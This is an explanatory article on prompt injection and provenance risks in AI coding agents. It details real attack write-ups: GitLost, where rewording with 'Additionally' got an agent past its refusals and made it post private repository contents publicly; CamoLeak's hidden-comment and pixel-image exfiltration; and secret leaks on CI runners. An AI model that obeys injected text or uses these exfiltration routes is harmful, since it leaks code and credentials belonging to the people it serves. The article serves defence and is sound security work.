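# Prompt injection and training-data provenance as security concerns for cloud-hosted AI coding tools

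## What does a cloud-hosted coding tool consist of, and what can it reach?

A cloud-hosted AI coding tool is a program that helps people write software by sending parts of their project to a language model on another company's servers. GitHub Copilot, Cursor (Grok Build since November 2026), Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all work this way. Early tools completed the line a programmer was typing. Most current ones can also open and edit files and run commands. A tool whose model can take such actions is called a coding agent.

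This arrangement raises two security concerns. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where the tool will read it and the model follows that text as an instruction. The other is training-data provenance, the record of where a model's training data came from, who handled it and how it changed. Customers of a hosted model usually don't have this record, and they can see the model's inputs and outputs but not its internals. Either weakness could let private code out of a company or bad code into it.

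### The model and the software around it

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and computes a likely continuation, using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The text is first converted into tokens, which are integers that stand for entries in the model's vocabulary, typically a short word or a piece of a longer one. All the text the model receives at one step is its context, and the context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once, input and output together. The model has no memory of the project outside its context, so any information it needs about the code has to be there.

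Some of the context is there before the user types anything. The system prompt contains standing instructions from the company that runs the model or makes the tool. A rules file contains standing instructions for a single project. Claude Code looks for one named CLAUDE.md, and several other agents use AGENTS.md. Rules files are usually stored with the project's code, so a developer who downloads a stranger's project also downloads any instructions the stranger put in them.

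The model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, opens files and runs commands. Anthropic writes in its glossary, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." Usually the harness runs on the developer's laptop and the model runs in a data centre.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose an automated test in a developer's project fails, and she types "fix this failing test" into an agent on her laptop. The harness builds a first request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what this request contains in Codex: a system message, descriptions of the tools the model may ask for, instructions written for that particular model, a note on which folders it may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user or project, the current folder, and finally her sentence. The request need not contain any of the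 project's source files yet.

Cursor starts collecting code earlier, when a developer opens a project with indexing switched on. The editor uploads the code in small chunks, and Cursor's servers compute embeddings from it, which are lists of numbers arranged so that pieces of code with similar meanings get similar numbers. According to Cursor's *Privacy and Data Governance*, the servers then discard the code and keep the embeddings, with line numbers and obfuscated file paths. When the developer asks about the failing test, the servers return the locations of related code, the editor reads those lines from the laptop's disk, and the lines go into the request. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* explains that requests go through Cursor's servers even when a developer uses her own account key with a model provider, because the company assembles the final prompt there.

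At the provider, the server converts the request into tokens and runs the model. The model outputs either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and specifies what to do with it, such as running the tests with the shell tool. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a plausible sequence for a nearly identical task, in which the agent runs the test suite, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again.

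The harness checks whether a call has permission before carrying it out. In Claude Code's manual mode, the developer sees an approval prompt before each file edit and shell command and can refuse. She can also list trusted commands in a settings file so that the harness runs them without asking, or choose a mode that accepts edits automatically. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and risky) reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones. Auto mode has been the built-in default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions since version 2.1.283. Software may well be approving the commands, so a customer who wants a person to approve them has to check the setting.

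Once approved, the command runs on the laptop, perhaps inside a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a program can access. The Codex sandbox covers the shell tool that comes with Codex, but Bolin notes that third-party tools have to enforce their own limits.

The harness then appends the command's output to the context and sends it all back to the model, which produces the next tool call or a final message. This cycle is called the agent loop, and one turn may involve hundreds of tool calls. Codex resends the conversation with every request, so a source file that the agent opened early on goes to the provider again at each later step. Error output and source files also share a single sequence of tokens with the developer's request, which is roughly why the model can mistake text planted in a file for an instruction. When the context window fills up, the harness replaces the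 conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost, so a caution is more durable in the rules file than in an early message.

### Autocomplete, local agents and cloud agents

How much harm a misled or badly trained model could do depends on where the tool runs.

Autocomplete has the least access. It reads the open file, sometimes with a little of the surrounding project, sends that text to a model and shows the suggestion that comes back. Nothing in the project changes until the developer accepts the suggestion. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, date this generation of tools to 2020–2022 and say it was exposed only to poisoned training data and manipulated output. Code still leaves the developer's machine. According to GitHub, the models behind Copilot's inline suggestions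 run on Microsoft's Azure cloud for business customers and at another company, Fireworks AI, for free and student users.

An agent on the developer's own machine can reach nearly everything the developer can. Claude Code can read the project folder, files elsewhere with permission, and the project's recent history, and it can run any command the developer could run. Gumbley and Ryan point out in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* that developers work with elevated privileges and put components directly into production systems, so an attacker who controls the assistant can move from the laptop to the company's infrastructure. Claude Code snapshots each file before editing it, so its edits can be reversed, but a snapshot can't undo changes that a command has made to a remote database.

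Data can leave a local agent by two routes. Contracts govern the expected route, which goes to the model provider. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company keeps commercial customers' data for 30 days by default and doesn't train generative models on it unless the customer opts in. It keeps individual subscribers' data for 30 days, or five years if they allow training. The unplanned route is any command or tool that contacts another internet address, which the provider's privacy terms don't cover.

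A cloud agent works on a copy of the project in a virtual machine that the provider runs. It can't access the developer's laptop, and providers usually restrict it further. Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com* says that Copilot's cloud agent can reach only its current repository (the stored project with its history) and receives only the secrets placed in its environment. It can push changes to only one branch, a separate line of development, and a person must review and merge them. GitHub also withholds comments from the agent if they were written by people without write access to the repository, so outsiders can't reach it through comments.

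The Copilot agent has a firewall for outgoing traffic, and its default list of permitted addresses includes the common sites for downloading software packages. GitHub says that the firewall doesn't cover MCP servers (outside tools, discussed below) or the set-up steps that run before the agent starts, and that sophisticated attacks may bypass it. The provider also holds more of the customer's code than before. Cursor says that cloud agents are its only feature that requires it to store code, which it keeps in encrypted copies and deletes when the agent finishes.

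Agents can also run on a continuous integration (CI) runner, a machine that automatically builds and tests a project whenever somebody changes it. Runners often hold credentials for publishing software or updating live systems. An event such as a new bug report may start an agent there with nobody present to approve its tool calls. GitHub acknowledges that text from untrusted users could then become part of the prompt. Its own automations ignore events from people without write access unless an administrator changes the setting, but a company that runs an agent in its own CI must set such rules itself. Whether this is safer than running the agent on a laptop seems to depend almost entirely on which credentials the runner holds and whose text can trigger the agent.

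### The companies behind one product

A developer who buys Copilot is dealing with several organisations. In July 2026 GitHub listed about two dozen models for it. OpenAI made several of these, and they run on OpenAI's servers and on GitHub's part of Azure. The Claude models come from Anthropic and are hosted by Amazon, Google or Anthropic. Raptor mini is an OpenAI model that Microsoft trained further. Kimi K2.7 Code comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but GitHub and Microsoft host it in the United States and don't send customers' prompts to Moonshot. The editor vendor, the host and the maker of the model may therefore be three different companies, and a customer can't identify the other two from the vendor's name alone.

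Cursor's chain is at least as long. According to Cursor, it includes Turbopuffer, which stores the code embeddings, and Exa, which receives web search queries that may derive from a customer's code. The chain can also change while a customer is using the product. In August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying its models to the product. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reported that OpenAI reversed this decision on 2 December under a new agreement, two days after the Cursor name was replaced by Grok Build.

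Anyone from a large vendor to a hobbyist can write extensions for these tools. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a common way to connect a model to outside programs and data. An MCP server is a program that provides such a connection, for instance to a bug tracker or a database. It can supply data, reusable prompts, and tools that the model may call. A skill is a set of written instructions for a particular kind of job, which the agent loads when the job comes up. A plugin packages skills, MCP connections and similar additions for easy installation. What extension writers write enters the context, and the code in their MCP servers may run with access to the customer's accounts.

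### How a model is made

Training a model means adjusting its weights, normally in stages. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text and code, much of it from the public internet, and corrects the weights slightly after each error. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to programming questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For coding tasks, the score can simply be whether the tests pass.

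Different companies can carry out different stages of training. A company can build its own product by further training an existing model, called the base model, as Microsoft did with Raptor mini and Cursor did with Composer 2, which it built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This is easiest with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. A company can publish all of a model's weights without disclosing anything about the text used to train it.

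### Where an attacker can get in

Security engineers distinguish between the confidentiality and the integrity of code. Confidentiality means that only authorised people and systems can read the code and the secrets stored with it, such as passwords and access keys. Integrity means that nobody has made unauthorised changes to the code. An attacker can break confidentiality alone by copying a private repository, or integrity alone by adding a weakness to a login routine. A hosted tool gives its provider access to the code by design, so the confidentiality concern is disclosure beyond what the customer agreed to.

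An attacker can enter at two points. The first is text that the trained model reads, such as a source file, a rules file, a bug report, a web page, or the output of a tool. This point is easy to reach. The least capable attacker Maloyan and Namiot consider has no access to private systems but can still post issues and code comments or publish a web page. The second point is the model's training data. An attacker there has to act long before the customer opens the tool and can't easily choose the victim, but the same altered model may serve every customer. The customer can inspect the files in her own project but not a hosted model's training data.

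When researchers find a flaw in a particular product, it often receives an identifier in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Each identifier includes a year and a serial number. CVE-2025-53773, for example, is a flaw in GitHub Copilot that Microsoft fixed in August 2025. The identifier doesn't indicate severity, which the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates from 0 to 10. In current versions, 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or more is critical. The base score reflects how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw, what access or help from a user the attack needs, and how much it damages confidentiality, integrity and availability (whether the system keeps working). It doesn't measure how likely an attack is, or whether one has happened.

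Both systems suit a defect in a known piece of software that its maker can repair, so they work fairly well for flaws in harnesses and extensions. They work much less well for problems in training data, because a customer may be unable to tell that tampered data caused a model's behaviour, and the fix may be to retrain the model.

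## What is prompt injection, and why does a coding tool follow text it was only meant to read?

In prompt injection, a model follows an attacker's text as an instruction. The attacker can type the text into an application (direct injection) or leave it in something the application will read while working for someone else, such as a web page or a file (indirect injection). Coding agents mainly face indirect injection, because the person typing the requests is normally the developer, who has no reason to attack their own project.

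### How the idea developed

The name caught on in September 2022, when the programmer Riley Goodside posted results from GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time. He had asked it to translate a passage into French. The passage contained a request to output something else, and the model followed that request, even when Goodside's prompt warned that the text might contain trick directions. A day later, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed calling this prompt injection and argued that it was a security flaw, since companies were building products by attaching strangers' text to a prewritten prompt. That same week, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that worked this way, and users soon got it to reveal its instructions.

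Those were direct injections, and the victim was the company that had built the application. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out that the user could be the victim instead and introduced the term indirect prompt injection. In one test, they put instructions in a part of a web page that browsers don't display. Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read whatever page the user had open, followed them. Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a known trick prompt, but similar text worked when it was inside a page.

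Greshake and colleagues also tested prompt injection on GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool. They put an instruction in a code comment inside a software package. If a developer opened the package in an editor, Copilot might include the comment in its context and change its suggestions to follow the instruction. This worked in small examples but much less well in larger applications, and they described it as "very sensitive to context". They couldn't tell how practical the attack would be because Copilot's method of choosing which snippets to send to the model was secret. There is much less uncertainty with a current agent, because it opens whole files and keeps them in its context as it works.

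People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break the safety rules its maker trained into it. Willison (2024) complained about this confusion and defined prompt injection as an attack on applications that combine trusted text from a developer with untrusted text from elsewhere (quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*). By this definition, a user who coaxes a chatbot into giving her a recipe for a weapon is jailbreaking it, not performing prompt injection. An injected instruction may request something developers do every day, such as running a script, so a model's safety training may not cause it to refuse.

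People still use the term "prompt injection" in different ways. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two standard catalogues of AI threats, OWASP's LLM Top 10 and MITRE ATLAS, count jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. A customer who buys "prompt injection protection" should therefore ask which attacks it covers.

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives a more formal definition for coding tools. It distinguishes the user's instruction, the codebase, and the external resources the user brings in, such as rules files, copied repositories and MCP servers. The attacker can write only to the external resources, and succeeds if the editor runs a terminal command that the user didn't authorise. This criterion is easy to test, but it leaves out attacks that make an agent write flawed code without running anything.

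### Why the model can't reliably tell who is speaking

When the harness assembles a request, it labels each part with a role tag. One tag marks the system prompt, another the user's message, and another the output of a tool. The server then turns everything, tags included, into a single sequence of tokens. From that sequence the model computes a probability for each possible next token:

$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n)$$

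Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the tokens so far, and $x_{n+1}$ is the next token. The formula has no separate input for who wrote a token or whether that person is allowed to give instructions. The tags are also tokens in this sequence, and they affect the output only to the extent that training has adjusted the weights to respond to them.

During training, developers reward a model for giving the system prompt priority over the user and for treating tool output as information rather than instructions. The model learns this as a tendency, much as it learns grammar, and the tendency can fail on text that differs from the training examples. No part of the model checks afterwards that it applied the rule.

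Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined the internal activity of several models to see what happens when the rule fails. They trained small classifiers, called role probes, to estimate from that activity which role a model assigns to a piece of text. For training, they wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of the different tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. They then relabelled messages from real users as tool output. Across four models, the probes still gave the user role a probability of 76–88%, because the messages sounded like a user.

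Ye and colleagues also linked this to behaviour by asking an agent to summarise a web page in which they had hidden a command to upload a private file. They kept the command the same and varied the words around it, over 1,000 attempts. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the command registered least as user text, and 70% of the time where it registered most. The relationship persisted when they controlled for the role stated in the surrounding words, so it doesn't just reflect a few phrases that happen to work well.

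Several models in the study resisted plain injected commands almost completely. Ye and colleagues attribute this to memory of familiar attacks, because attacks on the same models succeeded in more than half of attempts when the injected text also imitated the models' own style of reasoning. This would explain why a model can resist known attacks but fail on a new phrasing. They ran the probes only on models with 20 to 120 billion weights, and the largest hosted models may differ.

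A coding agent has to follow some of the instructions it reads in files. Developers want it to carry out the set-up steps in a README (the introductory document that comes with most projects), follow the rules file, and make the change requested in a bug report. An agent trained never to follow instructions in a file would be close to useless, so the model has to judge which instructions belong to the job.

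### A worked example

Suppose a developer downloads parcelrate, a small library that calculates shipping costs, and asks her agent to get its tests running. The README lists two ordinary set-up commands. An attacker has added a sentence telling AI coding assistants that they must also create an empty file with a certain name in the user's home folder before they run any tests. This file is harmless, but a real attacker would use the same steps to do something worse.

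1. The harness sends the first request. The context holds the system prompt, the descriptions of the available tools, any rules file, and the developer's sentence. It contains nothing from the attacker. The model outputs a tool call to open the README, which is a sensible start.

2. The harness opens the README and appends its text to the context with a tag for tool output. The developer's request and the attacker's sentence now sit in the same sequence of tokens. Nothing has gone wrong yet, because reading the README was part of the job.

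3. The model computes its next output. Two instructions in the README serve the developer's request and one doesn't, but all three come from the same file, in the same tone, and appear to concern the tests. A correct output would be a call to run the first set-up command. If the model outputs a call to create the attacker's file, this is the mistaken decision.

4. The harness checks whether the call has permission. It receives a well-formed request to create a file, with no record of which sentence led to it. If the settings allow such actions, it carries out the call. If they require approval, the developer sees an innocent-looking step in the middle of a set-up and may well click yes.

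5. The harness reports that the file exists, and the model goes on to run the tests, which pass. The closing message may not mention the file. The attacker's sentence stays in the context, where it can affect later steps until the session ends or the harness summarises it away.

If the library's real maintainer had needed an empty settings file for the tests and asked for one in the README, an almost identical tool call would have been right. If the developer had asked only what the library does, running even the two genuine set-up commands would have been wrong. The sentence alone therefore doesn't show whether it is an attack. Nakibly and Babo (2026) faced the same difficulty in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, a study of text on GitHub. They count text as an attack if it is meant to make another party's agent act against that party's interests, whatever the wording.

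### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programs use SQL to send commands to a database. A poorly written website might build a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types as a username. A visitor who types the right punctuation can end the username early and add another command, which the database then runs.

Programmers have a dependable fix, the parameterised query. The program sends the command with a placeholder where the username belongs:

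`select * from users where username = ?`

It passes the username separately. The database always treats the username as a value, even if it looks like a command, so the protection also works against inputs nobody has thought of.

In his first post, Willison hoped language models could have something similar, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already accepted the two separately, but that text in the data slot could still hijack it. Four days later, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023, he had added a note to the first post that this separation might be impossible with the current design of language models.

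The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, one of its technical directors, argued that the comparison gives experienced engineers false confidence because it leads them to expect a familiar fix. A database handles commands and values differently, so a fix can enforce that separation, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Training a model to favour instructions, or marking which passages are data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

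David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a "confused deputy" is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who has fewer. In the parcelrate example, the attacker can't write to the developer's home folder, but the developer's coding agent can. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy. David C doubts they can fix this one, so he advises designers to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit what the system can do when they do.

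His warning about the cure is convincing, though the statement that a model makes no distinction between instructions and data is a little too strong. When Ye and colleagues applied their probes to a correctly tagged conversation, the different roles showed up clearly, but wording could override the tags. For a security engineer the practical result is much the same, because a boundary that depends on an attacker's choice of words offers no guarantee. Ye and colleagues list as an open question whether different training or model design could make the boundary firm.

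### Where the text can come in

*Takedown* (2025), a study of how outsiders can compromise coding agents, found at least one route for indirect injection in every agent it examined. It groups the routes into four categories: the project folder, other files, web pages and tool descriptions. Rules files are especially useful to an attacker because the harness inserts them into every request, so the attack doesn't depend on the model deciding to open one. Developers also copy these files from strangers. Liu and colleagues took theirs from a public collection of Cursor rules that had 33,100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) and 2,800 copies. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) adds command output as another route, since a tampered test program can print any text and the harness will pass it to the model.

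| Channel | Who can write to it | Would a person see the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Comments in source code | Anyone whose code is in the project, including the authors of copied code | Yes, if she opens the file, but few people read all the code they import |
| README | The maintainers, and contributors whose changes they accept | Usually, unless the formatting hides it |
| Rules file | The same people, plus the authors of any rules copied from elsewhere | Yes, if she opens it, but the harness loads it without her doing so |
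| Hidden characters and formatting | Anyone who can write to the file or page that carries them | Not in the normal view, and some characters are invisible even in the raw text |
| Issues and pull requests (bug reports and proposed changes) | On most public projects, anyone with an account | The visible part only |
| Web pages | The site's owner, and anyone who can post there | Often not, because the agent fetches the page and the developer never opens it |
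| Package documentation | The package's publisher, or someone who has taken over the publisher's account | Only if she reads the documentation herself |
| MCP tool descriptions | Whoever writes or operates the MCP server | Rarely, because the description is there for the model |
| MCP tool results | Anyone who can add to the data behind the tool, such as a shared bug tracker | Only if she inspects the result |
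| Command output and error logs | The authors of any program that the agent runs, and sometimes outsiders whose input ends up in a log | Possibly, though long output is easy to skip |

Attackers need an insider's help to use some of these channels but not others. Nakibly and Babo contrast READMEs with issues and pull requests. Maintainers control a README and visitors' agents read it, so an attack there normally requires a maintainer who is willing to harm the project's users, or someone who has slipped a change past the maintainers. Strangers write issues and pull requests, and the maintainers' own agents read them, often with credentials that can change the project. GitHub closes part of this route by withholding strangers' comments from its cloud agent.

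A maintainer may not see all the text her agent reads in a bug report. GitHub never displays HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source, but an agent that receives the raw text gets them in full. An attacker can also use invisible Unicode characters or colour the text to match the background. GitHub removes some styling tricks that other websites leave in place when they show the same README. Willison (2025) reports in *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that Google's Antigravity coding tool followed instructions that PromptArmor, a security company, had planted in one-pixel type in an online integration guide.

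Hidden text is also too common to treat as proof of an attack. Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments. After they filtered out routine markers left by software, 3.4% still contained hidden text, most of it harmless, such as notes to human editors. About two thirds of the hidden text that addressed AI systems came from projects coordinating their own agents, for instance by marking which agent had claimed a task. A tool that deleted every hidden comment would break these arrangements, but leaving the comments in place is also risky, because anyone who can comment can imitate the markers.

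Injected instructions can also work in plain view. Liu and colleagues used straightforward, undisguised wording in their rules files and noted that developers may not check large external files line by line.

### The lethal trifecta, and attacks that only change code

The agent's access limits the harm an injected instruction can do. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers a test for one such harm, data theft. An agent is exposed if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. A tool that loads an image from a web address can leak data, because the agent can put the data in the address. A link that the user clicks can leak data in the same way.

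The test is useful because removing any one of the three prevents the theft. When researchers report such a flaw, vendors usually respond by blocking the route through which data leaves. Willison worries most about users who combine all three themselves by connecting several tools through MCP, where no single vendor can see the whole combination. Even one connection can provide all three. GitHub's MCP server, for example, could read public issues, read private repositories and publish pull requests.

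A coding agent on a developer's laptop has all three almost by default, because it can reach nearly everything she can, including other people's files and the internet.

An attack on the code itself can succeed with only one part of the trifecta, the untrusted content. For example, an agent might work on an open-source project inside a sandbox with no network connection and no credentials. A stranger files a bug report containing text that leads the agent to remove a check from the login code. A maintainer merges the change, and the project's users install it. The attacker doesn't need private data, because the code is public, and he doesn't need the agent to send him anything.

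Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a series on his blog, acknowledges that the trifecta covers only data theft. He welcomes a broader test from Meta, the Agents Rule of Two. Under this rule, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of the following in one session: untrustworthy input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. Because it includes the ability to change things, the rule also covers edits and commands.

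Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy input and the power to change things as "safe". Willison then objected that this combination can do damage even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" was meant to include any system that matters to the user's security. On that reading, an agent without such access could make only harmless changes, for example in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

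Ayzenberg's reading closes the gap, but it makes the rule strict for coding agents. The sandbox in the login example protects the machine, but the edited code leaves it when somebody merges the change. If that code will run in a real product, the repository is a sensitive system, and an agent that reads bug reports from strangers and edits the repository has all three properties. Cutting off the agent's internet access wouldn't change this. The altered code could even send data out from the company's servers once it was in use. Under Meta's rule such an agent needs supervision, which usually means that a person reviews its changes and has to notice the missing check.

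## How can injected text make the tool leak code and credentials?

An attacker who wants to exfiltrate (steal) private code through a coding agent needs the agent to read planted text, fetch the code, and put it where the attacker can see it. These steps match the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. The theft is hard to spot because coding agents routinely do all three.

Suppose a company keeps its app's code in a public repository and its server code in a private one, and has an agent answer bug reports on the public one. When a customer reports an error, the agent reads the report, opens the server code to find the cause, and posts an explanation. An attacker could write a report that gets the agent to follow the same steps but paste the server code into its public reply.

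1. The agent reads the planted text. Its job is to read what strangers write in bug reports, so a log of this step shows nothing unusual.

2. The agent fetches the private code with its own credentials. The system that stores the code checks whether those credentials allow the request, and they do. The attacker never logs in, so there are no failed passwords to notice.

3. The agent sends the code out through a channel it normally uses. VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* describes a group of attacks that the researcher Aonan Guan named "Comment and Control", in which stolen secrets can return in a comment or commit (a saved change to the project) that looks like ordinary agent activity. The attacker doesn't even need a server to receive them.

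A monitoring system that examines these actions one at a time may find nothing wrong. To detect the leak, it would have to connect reading the private file with posting the later public comment, and even that connection is innocent when the agent quotes a line of server code to explain an error.

### What the provider receives anyway

The server code in this example also goes to the model provider under a contract the customer has accepted, like any other file the agent opens. In exfiltration, someone outside that contract gets the code.

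The two problems need different remedies. A provider's promise to delete everything immediately doesn't stop an agent from posting a file in public. Even if the public post is blocked, any passwords a misled agent has read go to the provider with the next request, so a cautious company would replace them even if they never reached the attacker.

### GitLost: a public comment as the exit

The clearest published example is an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows that Noma Security calls GitLost. Sasi Levi, Noma's research lead, published it on 6 July 2026. GitHub Agentic Workflows runs a coding agent inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automating tasks when something happens in a repository. Teams write the agent's instructions in ordinary language, and either Claude or GitHub Copilot carries them out.

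Levi explains in *GitLost* that the vulnerable workflow started whenever somebody assigned an issue to a person. It read the issue's title and body, posted a comment in reply, and could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Each of these settings is reasonable for an agent that helps with support requests, but together they make all three steps possible.

Noma's researchers opened an issue in a public repository, written as a request from a vice president of sales who had just met a customer. It included a question about the README in a private repository. An automation assigned the issue, which started the workflow. The agent fetched the READMEs from both the public and the private repository and posted their contents in a public comment. The attacker needed no password, special access or programming skill. Levi says the attack also worked with workflows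 that start on other events.

GitHub's safeguards against this kind of request stopped some of the earlier attempts. Levi kept changing the wording until adding the word "Additionally" led the model to rephrase its answer instead of refusing. A reader quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) suggested that the word made the request seem like a continuation of the current task. That would fit what Ye and colleagues found about wording and roles, but it is only a guess. Models' outputs vary between attempts, so it's hard to say how much one word contributed.

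The demonstration was narrower than some headlines suggested. The run that Levi links to took place in a repository under Noma's own account, and the stolen file was a README. An outsider would presumably also have to know or guess a private repository's name, unless the agent could list them. In September, Cross (2026) wrote in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* that there were no confirmed reports of real attacks using this method. However, the same access would also have covered source code.

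People disagree about whether this is a flaw in GitHub's product. Levi calls it a critical vulnerability in Agentic Workflows, whereas Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blames the configuration. Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* points out that the agent did only what it was authorised to do. Somebody had to give the workflow access to private repositories, which supports blaming the configuration. But GitHub had told customers that it had planned for misled agents. In March 2026, its *Under the hood* (2026) stated that the design assumed an agent would try to "abuse legitimate channels to perform unwanted actions", which is a fair description of GitLost.

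Several of GitHub's protections did not address this attack. When the product entered public preview in June, GitHub (2026) listed read-only permissions by default, a sandbox behind a firewall, checks on the agent's output, and a separate job that scans proposed changes for threats. Read-only permissions prevent an agent from changing a private repository, but this attack only required reading one. The firewall restricts connections to outside addresses, but the stolen text never left GitHub. That leaves the output checks, which would have to detect that a harmless-looking paragraph came from a private file.

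SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* reports that Noma told GitHub about the flaw before publishing. Noma proposed adding a warning to the documentation about sharing access keys between repositories. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, GitHub hadn't added the warning when the story broke and didn't respond to questions from The Register. Kiteworks, which sells data-security products, later wrote that GitHub had updated its documentation but that Noma considered the design flaw still present. Kiteworks didn't describe the new text. GitHub doesn't appear to have publicly disputed the finding.

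Two other product changes affect the risk, though neither is clearly a response to Noma. In June, before Noma's publication, GitHub removed one reason to give a workflow a personal access token, which may open many repositories at once (*Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token*, 2026). GitHub made the product generally available in November, keeping read-only defaults and putting writing into separate jobs with their own permissions, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026). These protections don't cover custom jobs or workflows with direct write permission, so they still depend on how the customer sets up each workflow.

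Noma recommends giving agents only the access they need, limiting what they can post publicly, and keeping strangers' text separate from instructions. The access limit would have been enough here, because an agent that can't read private repositories can't post their contents, however an attacker words the request. Some support agents need to read private code to give useful answers, but a person could approve each of their comments before it appears.

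The same pattern had already appeared on developers' own machines. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes a 2025 attack by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner on agents connected to GitHub's MCP server. In a planted issue, they praised a project, complained that its author wasn't better known, and suggested that the agent read the READMEs of all the author's repositories and write about them. Because the agent could also submit pull requests, it could leak private details from those repositories in a proposed change to a public project.

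### CamoLeak: displayed images as the exit

A tool can also leak data just by displaying an answer. In June 2025 Omer Mayraz, a researcher at Legit Security, found an attack on GitHub Copilot Chat, the assistant that answers questions about code on GitHub's website. He called it CamoLeak and gave it a severity score of 9.6 out of 10.

Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how Mayraz planted instructions in a pull request's description, inside a comment that GitHub doesn't display. The project's owner got the usual notification, which didn't reveal the hidden text. When another user asked Copilot Chat to explain the pull request, the instructions entered the context of that user's chat. Copilot works with the permissions of whoever is asking, so it could open that user's private repositories, which Mayraz couldn't see.

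He first had Copilot encode private text in a web address and show it as a link. This worked, but the victim had to click the link. An image is better for an attacker because a browser automatically requests its address, including any stolen text in it.

GitHub had two barriers against this. Its pages carry a Content Security Policy, which lists the places a browser may load content from and excludes sites that GitHub doesn't own. Images from other sites come through a GitHub relay called Camo, which accepts only addresses that GitHub has signed. A model can't produce that signature, so Camo would reject any new address it made up to carry stolen text.

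Mayraz found a way to leak text without any new addresses. He got GitHub to sign a separate image address for each letter and symbol ahead of time and put them all in his hidden instructions. Copilot then spelled out the private text as a row of these images, each a single transparent pixel, so the victim saw nothing odd in the chat. The victim's browser loaded the images through Camo, and Mayraz read the text from the order in which the requests reached his server. In his tests, he extracted the description of an unpatched security flaw from a private project and had Copilot search a victim's code for Amazon cloud keys and send back the result.

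GitHub closed the channel on 14 August 2025 by turning off all images in Copilot Chat. According to MintMCP, GitHub also blocked this use of Camo, and the public first heard of the flaw on 8 October. The OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) classifies the case as an AI incident, although Mayraz's account covers only his own tests.

Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* discusses an earlier image leak in the version of the assistant built into the VS Code editor, which GitHub responded to by refusing images from untrusted domains. A list of trusted domains wouldn't have stopped CamoLeak, because its images came from a domain that GitHub owns. Turning off images entirely blocks such leaks whatever the domain, but Copilot can still follow hidden instructions, and links that users click remain a risk.

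### Secrets on CI runners

Credentials are often the most valuable things to steal on a CI runner. Programs there commonly receive passwords and access keys as environment variables, named values that the operating system gives a program when it starts. The agent itself usually needs at least one credential, the access key for its model provider.

Microsoft (2026) found in June that Claude Code's GitHub Action, the version that runs on GitHub's CI runners, could remove secrets from the environment of shell commands but had no equivalent protection for the agent's file-reading tool. An attacker could therefore write a GitHub issue that led the agent to open a system file listing the program's environment variables, including the company's key for Claude. Anthropic blocked access to these files in version 2.1.128. Such a gap is easy to leave because an agent often has several tools that can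 reach the same secret.

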